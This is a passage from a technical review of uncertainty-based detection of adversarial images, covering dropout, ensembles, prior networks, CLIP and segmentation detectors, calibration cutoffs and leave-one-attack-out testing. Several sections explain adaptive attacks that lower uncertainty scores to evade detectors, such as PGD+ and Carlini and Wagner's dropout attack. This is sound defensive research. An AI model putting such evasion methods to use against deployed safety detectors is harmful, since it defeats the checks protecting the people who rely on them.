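| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayes by Backprop | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The FGSM figures are inflated because many of the attacks failed. The function-space network on MNIST still labelled 42% of its FGSM images correctly, so its accuracy was already about 71% before any images were removed. Even allowing for this, the FGSM results in every row are more than 8 percentage points higher than random removal would give. FGSM images therefore remained detectable, and their uncertainty didn't fall below that of clean images.

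PGD reversed the result. It cut accuracy on attacked images to below 7% in every row, and average selective accuracy was under 50% in all but one. In most of those rows it was far below 50%, which means that removing the most uncertain images mainly removed clean ones. Lowering the cutoff would not have helped. Random noise of similar strength did little harm, with selective accuracy on a mixture of clean and noisy images staying above 97%, so the effect depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

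Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST is the exception, at 63.2%. A more accurate Bayesian method seems to preserve some useful disagreement, as would follow from Gal and Smith's argument. But on FashionMNIST the same method did slightly worse than random removal. The networks had only about 100,000 parameters, so it is unknown how larger ones would behave.

The last column shows results for PGD+, an attack that also targets the uncertainty score. It uses 40 steps to seek a wrong label and another 40 to lower the uncertainty, all within the original perturbation budget. The extra steps helped most against the function-space network on MNIST, where selective accuracy fell from 38.8% to 17.5%. They added little on CIFAR-10, because ordinary PGD had already brought the detectors close to the worst possible result. Lowering uncertainty can be hard in other settings. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian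 Predictive Models* (2025) found it easier to raise a network's entropy than to reduce it.

These results show that detection depends heavily on which attack is used for calibration. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, a cutoff calibrated on FGSM would look reasonable but miss most PGD images. Calibrating on PGD instead would set the cutoff so low that the detector flagged a large share of clean images.

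### Programming errors that made detectors look good

Feng and colleagues also re-examined the test in which Smith and Gal attacked photographs of cats and dogs. They found that the code leaked information between test images in the same batch, cropped noisy images badly, and ran the softmax twice. After they corrected these errors, removing uncertain images left accuracy flat or lowered it, even for the weakest attack. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. The AUCs of 0.73 and 0.07 from the original test are therefore unreliable.

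Running the softmax twice weakens an attack. The first pass turns logits into probabilities, and the second treats those probabilities as logits. With two classes, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 become 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss can't exceed 1.31 however wrong the network is. When the network is confident, the gradient of the loss almost vanishes, so the attack has little information about how to change the image.

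In another case, researchers reported that a network trained on MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 97% accuracy under PGD. Their attack averaged the gradients of separate networks instead of using the gradient of the average prediction, and very large logits made many of the gradients zero. Fixing these problems and a softmax that was applied twice reduced accuracy under attack to 2.2%.

Bugs of this kind can also affect calibration. A faulty attack tends to fail or produce images that barely cross the boundary. If those images have high uncertainty, the cutoff will be too high to detect a working version of the same attack. Before calibrating, a defender should check that the attack fools almost every image when the budget is large enough.

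### Larger attacks are not always easier to detect

Feng and colleagues left the effect of attack strength on detection to future research, but an earlier study of single-pass models had already measured it. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four networks that output a Dirichlet distribution:

- EvNet is an evidential network.
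- PriorNet also trains on unrelated data, for which it learns to output a flat distribution.
- DDNet learns to imitate the combined predictions of several ordinary networks.
- PostNet estimates how densely the training data cover the region around an input.

The uncertainty score was the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is highest when every set of class probabilities is equally likely. The researchers expected larger attacks to be easier to detect because they move an input further from the data.

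The table shows how well PGD attacks were detected at each attack radius (the largest L2 change allowed), measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots the share of flags that are correct against the detection rate. With equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, random scores give an area of about 50%, and the lowest possible area is $1 - \ln 2$, or 30.7%, when every attacked input scores below every clean one.

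| Dataset and model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PostNet | 57.7 | 66.3 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| MNIST, PriorNet | 67.7 | 83.2 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 92.1 | 82.9 |
| MNIST, DDNet | 53.4 | 57.1 | 68.5 | 83.9 | 96.0 | 86.3 |
| MNIST, EvNet | 54.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| Segment, PostNet | 95.6 | 73.5 | 47.0 | 42.3 | 53.4 | 82.7 |
| Segment, PriorNet | 86.7 | 83.3 | 38.0 | 31.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
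| Segment, DDNet | 76.1 | 83.5 | 45.4 | 32.4 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Segment, EvNet | 94.9 | 80.9 | 41.5 | 32.5 | 31.1 | 31.1 |

On MNIST, detection improved at first and then declined as the attack radius grew. It was often best when the attacks did little damage, which makes the high scores less impressive. PriorNet's best result was 97.1% at a radius of 0.5, where it still labelled 97.4% of the attacked images correctly. At a radius of 4.0, it labelled only 4.8% correctly, and detection had dropped to 82.9%. PostNet's detection was no better than chance at that radius.

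Segment is a tabular dataset. Each entry describes a patch of an outdoor picture by 18 measurements, and the model has to identify the patch as grass, brick or another class. Three of the four models ended near the theoretical minimum, which means almost every attacked entry had lower uncertainty than almost every clean one. The fourth, PostNet, recovered at large radii. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that this is because density estimation works better on tabular data than on images.

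On CIFAR-10, how well DDNet detected attacks of the same size depended on the attack method. At a radius of 4.0, it labelled 6% of FGSM images correctly and none of the PGD images, so both attacks nearly always worked. Yet its detection score was 76.5% for FGSM and 31.4% for PGD. A cutoff might catch many of the FGSM images, but it would flag clean images before PGD images.

Kopetzki and colleagues found that PostNet's detection of PGD images on CIFAR-10 fell to 31.2% with differential entropy, but with mutual information it was close to chance at small radii and rose to 80.7% at the largest. Their conclusion that no Dirichlet model can detect PGD attacks, whichever uncertainty measure it uses, is therefore a little too strong. They also trained the models on attacked inputs, which made the labels more robust but didn't improve detection.

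### Different attacks favour different scores

The best uncertainty score can depend on the attack, so switching to another score when one fails may not be enough. Schweighofer and colleagues trained sets of ten networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a reduced version of ImageNet. They attacked one network from each set with FGSM and PGD at 8/255, and kept only the attacks that changed a correct label to a wrong one, so failed attacks don't inflate their results.

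FGSM raised the entropy of the attacked network's prediction, and it raised the entropy of the ten networks' average prediction even more. Scores based on the average prediction's entropy separated clean and attacked images best, while scores that measured only disagreement among the networks did worse. PGD lowered the attacked network's entropy but left the average prediction's entropy slightly higher than for clean images. Under PGD, disagreement among the networks separated clean and attacked images best.

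The other nine networks help because the attack wasn't aimed at them. Schweighofer and colleagues expect that attacking the average prediction would give fairly similar results, since images that fool one network often fool others like it. The results in *Attacking Bayes* are a reason to doubt this, because its attacks did target the average prediction and usually left less uncertainty than clean images have. But none of the paper's four methods combined networks trained separately from different starting points, so the question remains open for such sets.

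Schweighofer and colleagues then reversed the usual assumption and treated low uncertainty as a sign of attack. For PGD, the attacked network's own entropy went from the worst score to the best. A defender could add a second, lower cutoff and also flag images whose uncertainty falls below it. However, many clean images are also very easy to classify, so this would cause false alarms. An attacker could also stop PGD earlier, when the entropy matches that of an ordinary image. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that an attack that limits the change in entropy would make this kind of detection useless.

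### Suppressed uncertainty in CLIP

CLIP is a widely used model that matches images with text. It compares each picture with a short description of every class, so it can classify pictures from a dataset without training on it. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with PGD, CW and AutoAttack. Each attack ran for 100 steps and could change pixel values by at most 1/255, or one brightness level. Average accuracy fell from 64% to less than 6%.

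Predictive entropy also fell on most of the datasets under all three attacks. The size of the drop varied, but an upper cutoff can't detect an attack that lowers entropy. The budget was tiny, so an attack doesn't need to change an image much to suppress uncertainty. CLIP resists attacks so poorly that many small steps within one brightness level can apparently move an image well into a wrong class.

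A defender who calibrates on CW needs to know which version an attacker would use, because different versions can affect uncertainty differently. In Feinman and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a version that altered few pixels raised the dropout variance of 93% of images. The CLIP test used a different model and measured entropy instead of dropout variance, but its CW attack also had a different goal. A search for the smallest change can stop at the decision boundary, while one with a fixed budget and 100 steps can continue past it.

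As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose retraining CLIP's image network on attacked images. They treat the model's outputs as evidence in a Dirichlet distribution and penalize differences between the distributions for an attacked image and its clean original. Retraining reduced the attacks' suppression of uncertainty and raised average accuracy under PGD to 32%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 64% to 54%. Uncertainty on clean images was also higher than in the original model, so any existing cutoff would need to be recalculated.

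If this penalty worked perfectly, an attacked image would have exactly the same uncertainty as its clean original, and no cutoff could separate them. The penalty isn't designed for detection, and failing to detect attacks would be harmless if the model also recovered the correct label. But the retrained model still mislabels most attacked images.

Attacks don't always suppress uncertainty, even when they are iterative. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tested a dropout network that identifies landmines and other unexploded ordnance. One clean image had an uncertainty of 0.222, and both FGSM and PGD raised it substantially, PGD more so. In *Attacking Bayes*, PGD lowered the uncertainty of dropout networks, so a defender who sees PGD raise one network's uncertainty can't assume it will do the same to another's.

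## Testing a cutoff on attacks left out of its calibration

A defender can't test an alarm on attacks that don't exist yet, but can set the cutoff without some existing attacks and then check how many images from those attacks the alarm catches. Leaving out each attack in turn is called a leave-one-attack-out test. It can also be used to check Santhanam and Grnarova's view that any attack will do for setting a cutoff.

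### The procedure

1. List the attacks with their exact settings, and group close relatives together.
2. Divide the clean images into a calibration set and a test set before attacking any of them. Otherwise the two samples could contain differently attacked copies of the same photograph.
3. Leave out one attack or group, and calibrate on the rest. Choose the score, the number of dropout passes and $k$ without looking at the attack left out.
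4. Freeze the cutoff.
5. Attack the test images with the left-out attack, keep those that fool the network, and report the share that the alarm flags.
6. Report the share of clean test images that the alarm flags at the same cutoff.
7. Repeat with a different attack left out.

A quicker version calibrates once, on one or a few attacks, and tests all the others at the same cutoff. The table applies this test to invented attacks whose scores follow normal distributions. The frozen cutoff of 0.12 comes from the known attack in the earlier worked example with $k = 3$ and flags 1% of clean images. Attack S is that example's unseen attack. For each attack, the last two columns show the cutoff that would give the highest accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

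| Left-out attack | Mean score | Standard deviation | Caught at 0.12 | Best cutoff | Accuracy at best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.28 | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.140 | 99.8% |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.129 | 99.4% |
| R | 0.22 | 0.05 | 97.7% | 0.118 | 98.4% |
| S | 0.10 | 0.04 | 31% | 0.078 | 77% |
| Average | | | 82% | | 94% |

The average detection rate is 82%, but an attacker who uses S gets past the alarm 69% of the time. The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Adding four more attacks that score like P would raise it to 91% without improving the alarm. A useful report therefore gives the rate for every attack and highlights the lowest.

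The even higher accuracies in the last column don't come from a test of unseen attacks, because finding the best cutoff for S requires scoring labelled images from S, which makes them part of the calibration sample. The four best cutoffs also differ, and the alarm can use only one, because the defender doesn't know which attack, if any, produced an incoming image. A cutoff of 0.078 for every image would flag 17% of clean images.

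False alarms also matter when the cutoff changes between rounds. Suppose the defender calculates a cutoff with $k = 2$ for each calibration attack and uses the lowest. The cutoff is again 0.12 when S is left out, but it falls to 0.02 when any other attack is left out, because S is then in the calibration sample. At 0.02, the alarm catches nearly every image from the left-out attack but also flags 84% of clean images.

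An AUC can't replace a test at a frozen cutoff, because it summarizes performance across all possible cutoffs. If an attack's scores had a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.01, its AUC against the clean images would be 0.97, but a cutoff of 0.12 would catch only 16% of its images.

### Close relatives and changed settings

FGSM, BIM and PGD are closely related, so calibrating a cutoff on BIM and testing it on PGD with the same budget and number of steps reveals little about how it performs on unseen attacks. A harder test is to calibrate on DeepFool, CW and attacks that change only a few pixels, then test on FGSM, BIM and PGD, or the other way round.

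The same attack can behave very differently under different settings, as BIM did in Feinman and colleagues' tests when its stopping rule changed. A thorough test therefore also varies each attack's strength and stopping rule.

*Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) shows how much such settings matter. Its detector, SFAD, uses small extra classifiers trained on the outputs of a network's last three layers. It flags an image if these classifiers aren't confident enough, if a learned rejection score is too low, or if their label differs from the original network's. The paper sets the cutoffs on clean images, aiming for at most 10% false alarms, so every attack is unseen. The table shows the share of successful attacks that SFAD detected, with budgets given as fractions of the brightness range.

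| Budget | FGSM, MNIST | PGD, MNIST | FGSM, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| 0.1 | 97.1% | 96.3% | 88.4% | 66.7% |
| 0.2 | 97.0% | 68.1% | 99.4% | 68.7% |
| 0.4 | 99.8% | 58.9% | 100% | 68.7% |

On MNIST, SFAD detects FGSM and PGD images about equally well at a budget of 0.1. At 0.4, it catches nearly all the FGSM images but misses about four in ten of the PGD images, a difference that testing only at 0.1 wouldn't reveal. Stronger attacks aren't always harder to detect, though, since detection of FGSM on CIFAR-10 improved with attack strength.

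The confidence an attack is designed to produce can matter even more. On CIFAR-10, SFAD caught 87.4% of ordinary CW images but only 40.3% of those from a version of CW designed to produce high-confidence mistakes. On MNIST, it caught at least 97.8% of both.

A test can also vary the network used to make the attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues made attacked images with two substitute networks and tested them against the original network and its detector, SFAD. They counted an image as handled if SFAD flagged it or the original network still classified it correctly. For PGD at 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the share of images handled fell from 66.7% with the original network to 17.7% and 13.9% with the substitutes. On MNIST at 0.4, it rose from 58.9% to 92.0% and 83.0%.

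Detection rates also depend on how many false alarms the tester allows. When the researchers lowered the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% on MNIST, detection of most attacks fell by at most 4 percentage points, but detection of PGD at 0.2 and 0.4 fell sharply. They attribute this mainly to the learned rejection score, which benefits most from a higher false alarm rate. Many PGD images must have scored only slightly beyond the looser cutoff, so the detection rate at 10% poorly predicts the rate at a stricter setting.

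### From FGSM to other attacks

The best evidence that calibration can transfer comes from a detector that measures distance instead of uncertainty. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features of the training images in each class, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary within classes. They then measure how far a new image's features lie from the nearest class average:

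$$D(x) = \min_c \left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ contains the image's features at one layer and $\mu_c$ is their average for class $c$. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to changes in features that normally vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance for the first feature and 25 for the second.

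The detector calculates this distance at several layers, after making a small change to the image that reduces the distance and helps separate normal images from abnormal ones. A logistic regression then learns how much weight to give each layer. Lee and colleagues trained the regression on 10% of the test images and evaluated it on the rest. In one experiment they trained it on the same attack used in testing, and in another only on FGSM.

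The table gives the AUCs for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last two columns are for a comparison detector that combines Feinman and colleagues' density estimate with the highest softmax probability.

| Dataset and attack | Distance, trained on same attack | Distance, trained on FGSM | Density and softmax, trained on same attack | Density and softmax, trained on FGSM |
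|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 99.6% | 98.9% | 82.3% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% | 81.1% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 95.8% | 93.9% | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-100, BIM | 96.9% | 96.4% | 83.7% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 85.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-100, CW | 91.8% | 91.0% | 77.4% | 73.7% |
| SVHN, BIM | 97.2% | 95.4% | 66.2% | 43.2% |
| SVHN, DeepFool | 95.7% | 72.2% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
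| SVHN, CW | 92.2% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 67.9% |

Training the distance detector on FGSM alone, a simple attack, lowered its AUC only slightly, except against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With a DenseNet, another type of classifier, the drop was never more than 2 percentage points.

However, the researchers froze the layer weights but measured performance across all cutoffs, so these results don't show that a cutoff transfers. The results also don't carry over to dropout uncertainty. An uncertainty-based detector tends to catch DeepFool more easily than a long iterative attack, but for the distance detector trained on FGSM, DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect on all three datasets and BIM was the easiest.

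The comparison detector is closer to an uncertainty alarm. With the DenseNet on CIFAR-10, its AUC against BIM was 96.8% when it had trained on BIM but 3.1% when it had trained on FGSM. An AUC of 3.1% means that, given one clean image and one attacked image, the detector almost always rated the clean one as more suspicious. Its two inputs still separated the groups, since reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 96.9%. The regression had apparently learned a relationship from FGSM that is reversed for BIM, so no cutoff would have made the alarm useful.

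### Attacks on image segmentation

Kira Maag and Asja Fischer tested how well uncertainty scores transfer to unseen attacks in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) uses the averages over each image of entropy, two similar measures and the probability of each class. The follow-up, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024), adds more attacks and a detector that examines the entropy of every pixel.

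| Detector | What it examines | Images used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Average entropy | None, but it needs a cutoff |
| OCSVM | All the averages | Clean only |
| Ellipse | All the averages | Clean only |
| CrossA | All the averages | Clean and attacked |
| Heatmap (2024 only) | Entropy of every pixel | Clean and attacked |

The attacked training images all came from a weak form of FGSM, which changes each pixel to push the network towards the class it considers least likely. The attack changed brightness values by at most 2 steps. The 2023 study used an iterative version and the 2024 study a single-step one. The researchers chose a weak attack because they thought it might help the detectors recognize subtle changes.

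The test attacks included FGSM at 4, 8 and 16 steps, which differ more in strength than in method. They also included attacks made for segmentation, such as one that removes pedestrians from the network's output but leaves the other classes unchanged. In the 2023 study, CrossA reached 96.9% accuracy against this attack on one network, although the attack affects only a small part of the image.

Results against untargeted iterative FGSM were much weaker. This attack made the networks assign large areas to a few classes with little uncertainty. Maag and Fischer note that the average uncertainty was lower than for clean images, which could itself reveal the attack.

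Training on attacked images didn't always help. In the 2024 study, CrossA clearly outperformed the other detectors on two transformer networks, but on DDRNet the detectors trained only on clean images outperformed both CrossA and Heatmap. Maag and colleagues conclude that, for DDRNet, the weak FGSM images didn't provide information that generalized to the other attacks.

The 2024 paper's main figure, 89.36%, is the average "optimal" detection accuracy across attacks and networks. Each optimal accuracy is the highest that the researchers found after trying 40 evenly spaced cutoffs. The paper doesn't state which of the five detectors the average covers. CrossA and Heatmap may never have been trained on the test attack, but choosing the optimal cutoff still requires knowing which test images are attacked.

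The accuracy figure also combines missed attacks and false alarms. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, an accuracy of 89.36% could mean catching every attack while wrongly flagging 21% of clean images, or catching 79% of attacks with no false alarms. The researchers also measured detection with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, which is closer to how a detector would work in practice.

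### One cutoff for ten attacks

With a single cutoff of 0.1, the sliding-mask detector in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* did worst against BIM and the one-pixel attack. Its accuracy was above 90% for JSMA and DeepFool but only above 60% for BIM. Guessing gives 50% on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

A single cutoff is more realistic than one chosen for each attack. But the paper recommends 0.1 after comparing accuracy at different cutoffs on all ten attacks, so strictly speaking none of them is unseen.

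The paper's more detailed results use the best cutoff for each attack. The table shows six of these results for a network with 96% accuracy and a 7 × 7 mask. The false alarm rates are calculated from the detection rates and the share of flags that were correct.

| Attack | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
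| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76% |
| One-pixel | 77% | 30% | 73.5% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

The alarm detected 81% of BIM images but also flagged 56% of clean images. The false alarm rates vary far too much for these results to come from one cutoff. With the strict cutoff that suits JSMA, the alarm would probably catch far fewer BIM images than the table shows.

With a less accurate network, even the best cutoffs could be almost useless. On a ResNet-50 with 79.1% accuracy, the best cutoff for BIM flagged 94% of attacked images and 91% of clean ones. The best cutoff for the one-pixel attack flagged 11% of attacked images and 9% of clean ones. Although the first cutoff flagged most images and the second flagged few, both had a detection accuracy close to 50%.

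### A rejection rule optimized without attacks

*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) studies a classifier that tells AI-generated images from natural ones. The system combines six uncertainty measures and rejects a prediction when the combined uncertainty exceeds a cutoff. Particle swarm optimization, a search method, chooses the weights of the measures and the cutoff.

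The researchers searched for each measure's cutoff on 16,000 unattacked test images, half natural and half from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They looked for the cutoff that gave the highest sum of four rates: the shares of correct predictions accepted and of incorrect predictions rejected, each calculated separately for natural and AI-generated images. The classifier got only 33 images wrong, so the two rejection rates depended on very few images. Rejecting one more of the 14 misclassified natural images raised the sum as much as accepting about 570 more correctly classified natural images.

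The table compares the combined score with five of the individual measures. The Gaussian process variance rises as an image's features move away from those of the training images. The two Fisher measures are based on how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the classifier's parameters. The second column gives the share of correctly classified clean images that were rejected, and the columns after it give the share of misclassified attacked images that were rejected at each budget.

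| Measure | Clean | FGSM 0.01 | FGSM 0.03 | FGSM 0.05 | PGD 0.01 | PGD 0.03 | PGD 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 33% | 43% | 53% | 51% | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Gaussian process variance | 3% | 51% | 67% | 65% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Dropout predictive entropy | 79% | 47% | 46% | 49% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Dropout mutual information | 77% | 42% | 46% | 51% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Total Fisher information | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
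| Fisher entropy | 15% | 10% | 9% | 5% | 0.02% | 100% | 0% |

Yumlembam and colleagues apply the cutoffs unchanged to images from other generators but don't state whether they also used the same cutoffs for attacks. If they did, the combined score's average detection rate of 61% comes with false alarms on a third of correctly classified clean images. They describe the combined score as rarely rejecting correct predictions under attack, but that result covers only attacked images that the classifier still got right.

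The averages for some of the other measures are even less informative. Fisher entropy rejected an average of 21% of the misclassified images, but that average combines one result of 100% with five of 10% or less. Total Fisher information rejected every PGD image, whether or not the classifier got it right.

The Gaussian process variance did best overall, while both dropout measures did worse against PGD than against FGSM. The Gaussian process compares an image's features with those of the training images, as the distance detector of Lee and colleagues does, so an image can still look unusual even when an attack has made the classifier confident.

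## Attacks designed to keep uncertainty low

A leave-one-attack-out test uses attacks designed without the detector in mind. An adaptive attack is the hardest kind of unseen attack because the attacker chooses it after the defender has set the uncertainty threshold.

For a clean image $x$, the attacker's ideal is the lowest uncertainty score among all the altered images that stay within the perturbation budget and get a wrong label:

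$$u_{\min}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} u(x+\delta), \quad \text{where } x+\delta \text{ gets a wrong label}$$

The alarm protects image $x$ only if $u_{\min}(x)$ is above the cutoff. The mean-minus-k rule uses the average and spread of scores from ordinary attacks, which give little information about this minimum. In the earlier worked example, a cutoff of 0.12 missed 0.13% of the known attack's images. If an attacker could make 1,000 altered versions of one image, with scores that varied independently in the same way, the chance that at least one escaped detection would be 74%.

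Real attackers search more efficiently by using an objective that rewards both a wrong label and a low uncertainty score, as the PGD+ attack of Feng and colleagues does.

### Dropout variance with a cutoff of 0.02

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors, including the dropout score of Feinman and colleagues. They ran each image through the network 30 times and summed the variances of the class probabilities. On MNIST, a cutoff of 0.02 caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images and flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones.

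The detector flagged only 75% of CW images on MNIST, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it. It flagged 95% on CIFAR-10, but the paper doesn't report a false alarm rate for that test.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector together. Their first attempt combined the two in a single function, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to a difference in scale: the uncertainty score was computed from probabilities and the rest of the function from logits, so the search could not balance them. Anyone who stopped there might have concluded that the detector was fairly robust.

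Their second attempt looked for images that many dropout versions of the network gave the same wrong label. When the versions agree, the variance is low, so the attack didn't need to lower the uncertainty score separately. It succeeded 98% of the time.

That figure comes from an attack with no perturbation budget, because CW keeps the change small but doesn't cap it. On MNIST, the average L2 change rose from 2.05 for an undefended network to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which was still imperceptible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 1.1 is more than twice RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker limited to that budget might succeed much less often, but the paper doesn't measure this.

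### Why randomness made the attack more expensive

Suppose every dropout pass is almost certain of its answer, and a share $q$ of the passes choose one class while the rest choose another. The summed variance is then $2q(1-q)$. If one pass in 30 disagrees, the variance is 0.064, more than three times the cutoff, so the attacker needs all 30 to agree. For that to happen 98% of the time, a random pass on the image must disagree less than once in about 1,500. Milder disagreements would raise the variance less, but an ordinary attack only has to fool the network once, with dropout off.

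The attacker can't know which units the defender's dropout will switch off, so the image has to work against versions of the network that the attacker never tried. This is much like attacking a network whose weights are secret. Carlini and Wagner found that attacking a separately trained CIFAR-10 network required a change about four times as large as usual, which is similar to the fivefold increase for dropout.

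Randomness didn't prevent the attack because the dropout versions are so similar. As Smith and Gal suggested, dropout produces only small variations on one trained network, so a change that fools many versions will probably fool most of the others. On MNIST, 90% of the images that evaded the dropout detector also worked against a network trained on different data. Making the change another 15% larger raised the share to 98%. Keeping the network's weights secret therefore adds little protection against an attacker who has already overcome the randomness.

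Carlini and Wagner nevertheless considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken and the most promising direction for further work.

### Attacks on the score alone

An attacker can evade detection by lowering an image's uncertainty score without changing its predicted label if the classifier already gets the image wrong or the image shows something the classifier never learned. Kopetzki and colleagues proposed attacks of this kind in 2020.

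*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which lower the uncertainty score, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it and can overwhelm the people reviewing flagged images with false alarms. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, an underconfidence attack raised the entropy of a Bayesian network's predictions on handwritten digits, which made the network nearly useless for telling them apart from unfamiliar images.

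Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks, on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They attacked dropout networks, a set of five separately trained networks, and a single-pass method that measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre. The set of five was the least robust. At 8/255, every attack cut its variance to around a millionth, compared with around a ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout.

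One of these attacks pushed images towards a wrong class. The tests by Feng and colleagues did not show whether separately trained networks would still disagree about an image if the attack targeted all of them. Under this attack, five networks mostly didn't. A larger set might disagree more often, but it would need more computation.

In another test, the researchers mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain images mainly removed the unfamiliar ones. As the attack on the unfamiliar images grew stronger, this rule began to remove the familiar ones first. A defender who uses one uncertainty threshold to detect both attacks and unfamiliar images could therefore fail to detect either.

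The paper's summary of earlier work also places the 96% detection rate on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner measured it on MNIST.

### Counting only attacks that escape

Studies often report how many attacks fool the classifier separately from how many the detector catches. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, instead combine the two in a joint success rate:

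$$\text{JSR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{attempts that fool the classifier and escape the alarm}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

If an attacker aims for a particular wrong label, only that label counts as a success. The success rate depends on the uncertainty cutoff, so it is reported at the cutoff where it equals the false alarm rate.

In the worked example, the mean score is 0.05 for clean images and 0.10 for the unseen attack. If that attack always fools the classifier, the two rates are equal at a cutoff of 0.071, where both are 24%. If it fools the classifier only half the time and the scores stay the same, the rates are equal at 0.080, where both are 16%. A defence can therefore do better on this measure by resisting attacks as well as by detecting them.

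If every attempt fools the classifier and attacked images have the same distribution of scores as clean ones, the joint success rate is 50%. A higher rate means attacked images tend to score lower than clean ones.

A joint success rate of 25% also means the detector flags 25% of clean images. Most systems would need a higher cutoff, which would let more attacks go undetected.

### Training a network to doubt attacked images

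Prior networks appeared earlier as PriorNet, in the tests by Kopetzki and colleagues. Malinin and Gales trained one on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 photographs and FGSM images as examples that should produce high uncertainty. Iterative attacks not designed to evade the detector had a joint success rate of at most 15% against this network, but over 90% against an ordinary network and a dropout network.

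*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) changes the training so that the network learns to give an attacked image its correct label, but with little evidence. In one example of the training targets, the correct class has a Dirichlet parameter of 101 for a clean image and 2 for an attacked one, and every other class has a parameter of 1. With ten classes, the parameters add up to 110 and 11. The uncertainty score described earlier for evidential networks is the number of classes divided by this sum, which gives 0.09 for the clean image and 0.91 for the attacked one. The alarm uses mutual information instead, which also rises when there is little evidence.

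The adaptive attack tried to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes and leave the rest of the prediction unchanged. A perfect swap changes the label but not the entropy. On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate against the prior network was 25% after 1,000 steps. The rate reached 50% against the ordinary network, a network with standard adversarial training, and dropout versions of both. On CIFAR-100, the prior network's advantage was smaller, though attacking that network still took many more steps.

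Attacks made on a second prior network, trained on the same data from a different starting point, all failed against the original. Images from Carlini and Wagner's dropout attack usually worked against a second network, but that attack searched for images that would fool many versions of a network, while the prior-network attack targeted only one.

The biggest gap in these tests is that the attack didn't target mutual information, the score used for detection. It matched the class probabilities, but mutual information also depends on the total evidence. Doubling every Dirichlet parameter, for example, lowers the mutual information without changing the probabilities. Malinin and Gales also tried an attack that matched the whole distribution, but it was harder to optimize and did less damage. The 2018 paper had used that weaker approach against its prior networks, so its results may overstate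 the networks' resistance.

Carlini and Wagner's first attempt against dropout also failed because of a poor objective. A better objective, or more than 1,000 steps, might likewise raise the 25%. Malinin and Gales limited the largest change their attacks could make to any pixel. They leave adaptive attacks that measure the size of the change in other ways, including CW, to future work.

### Adversarially trained models

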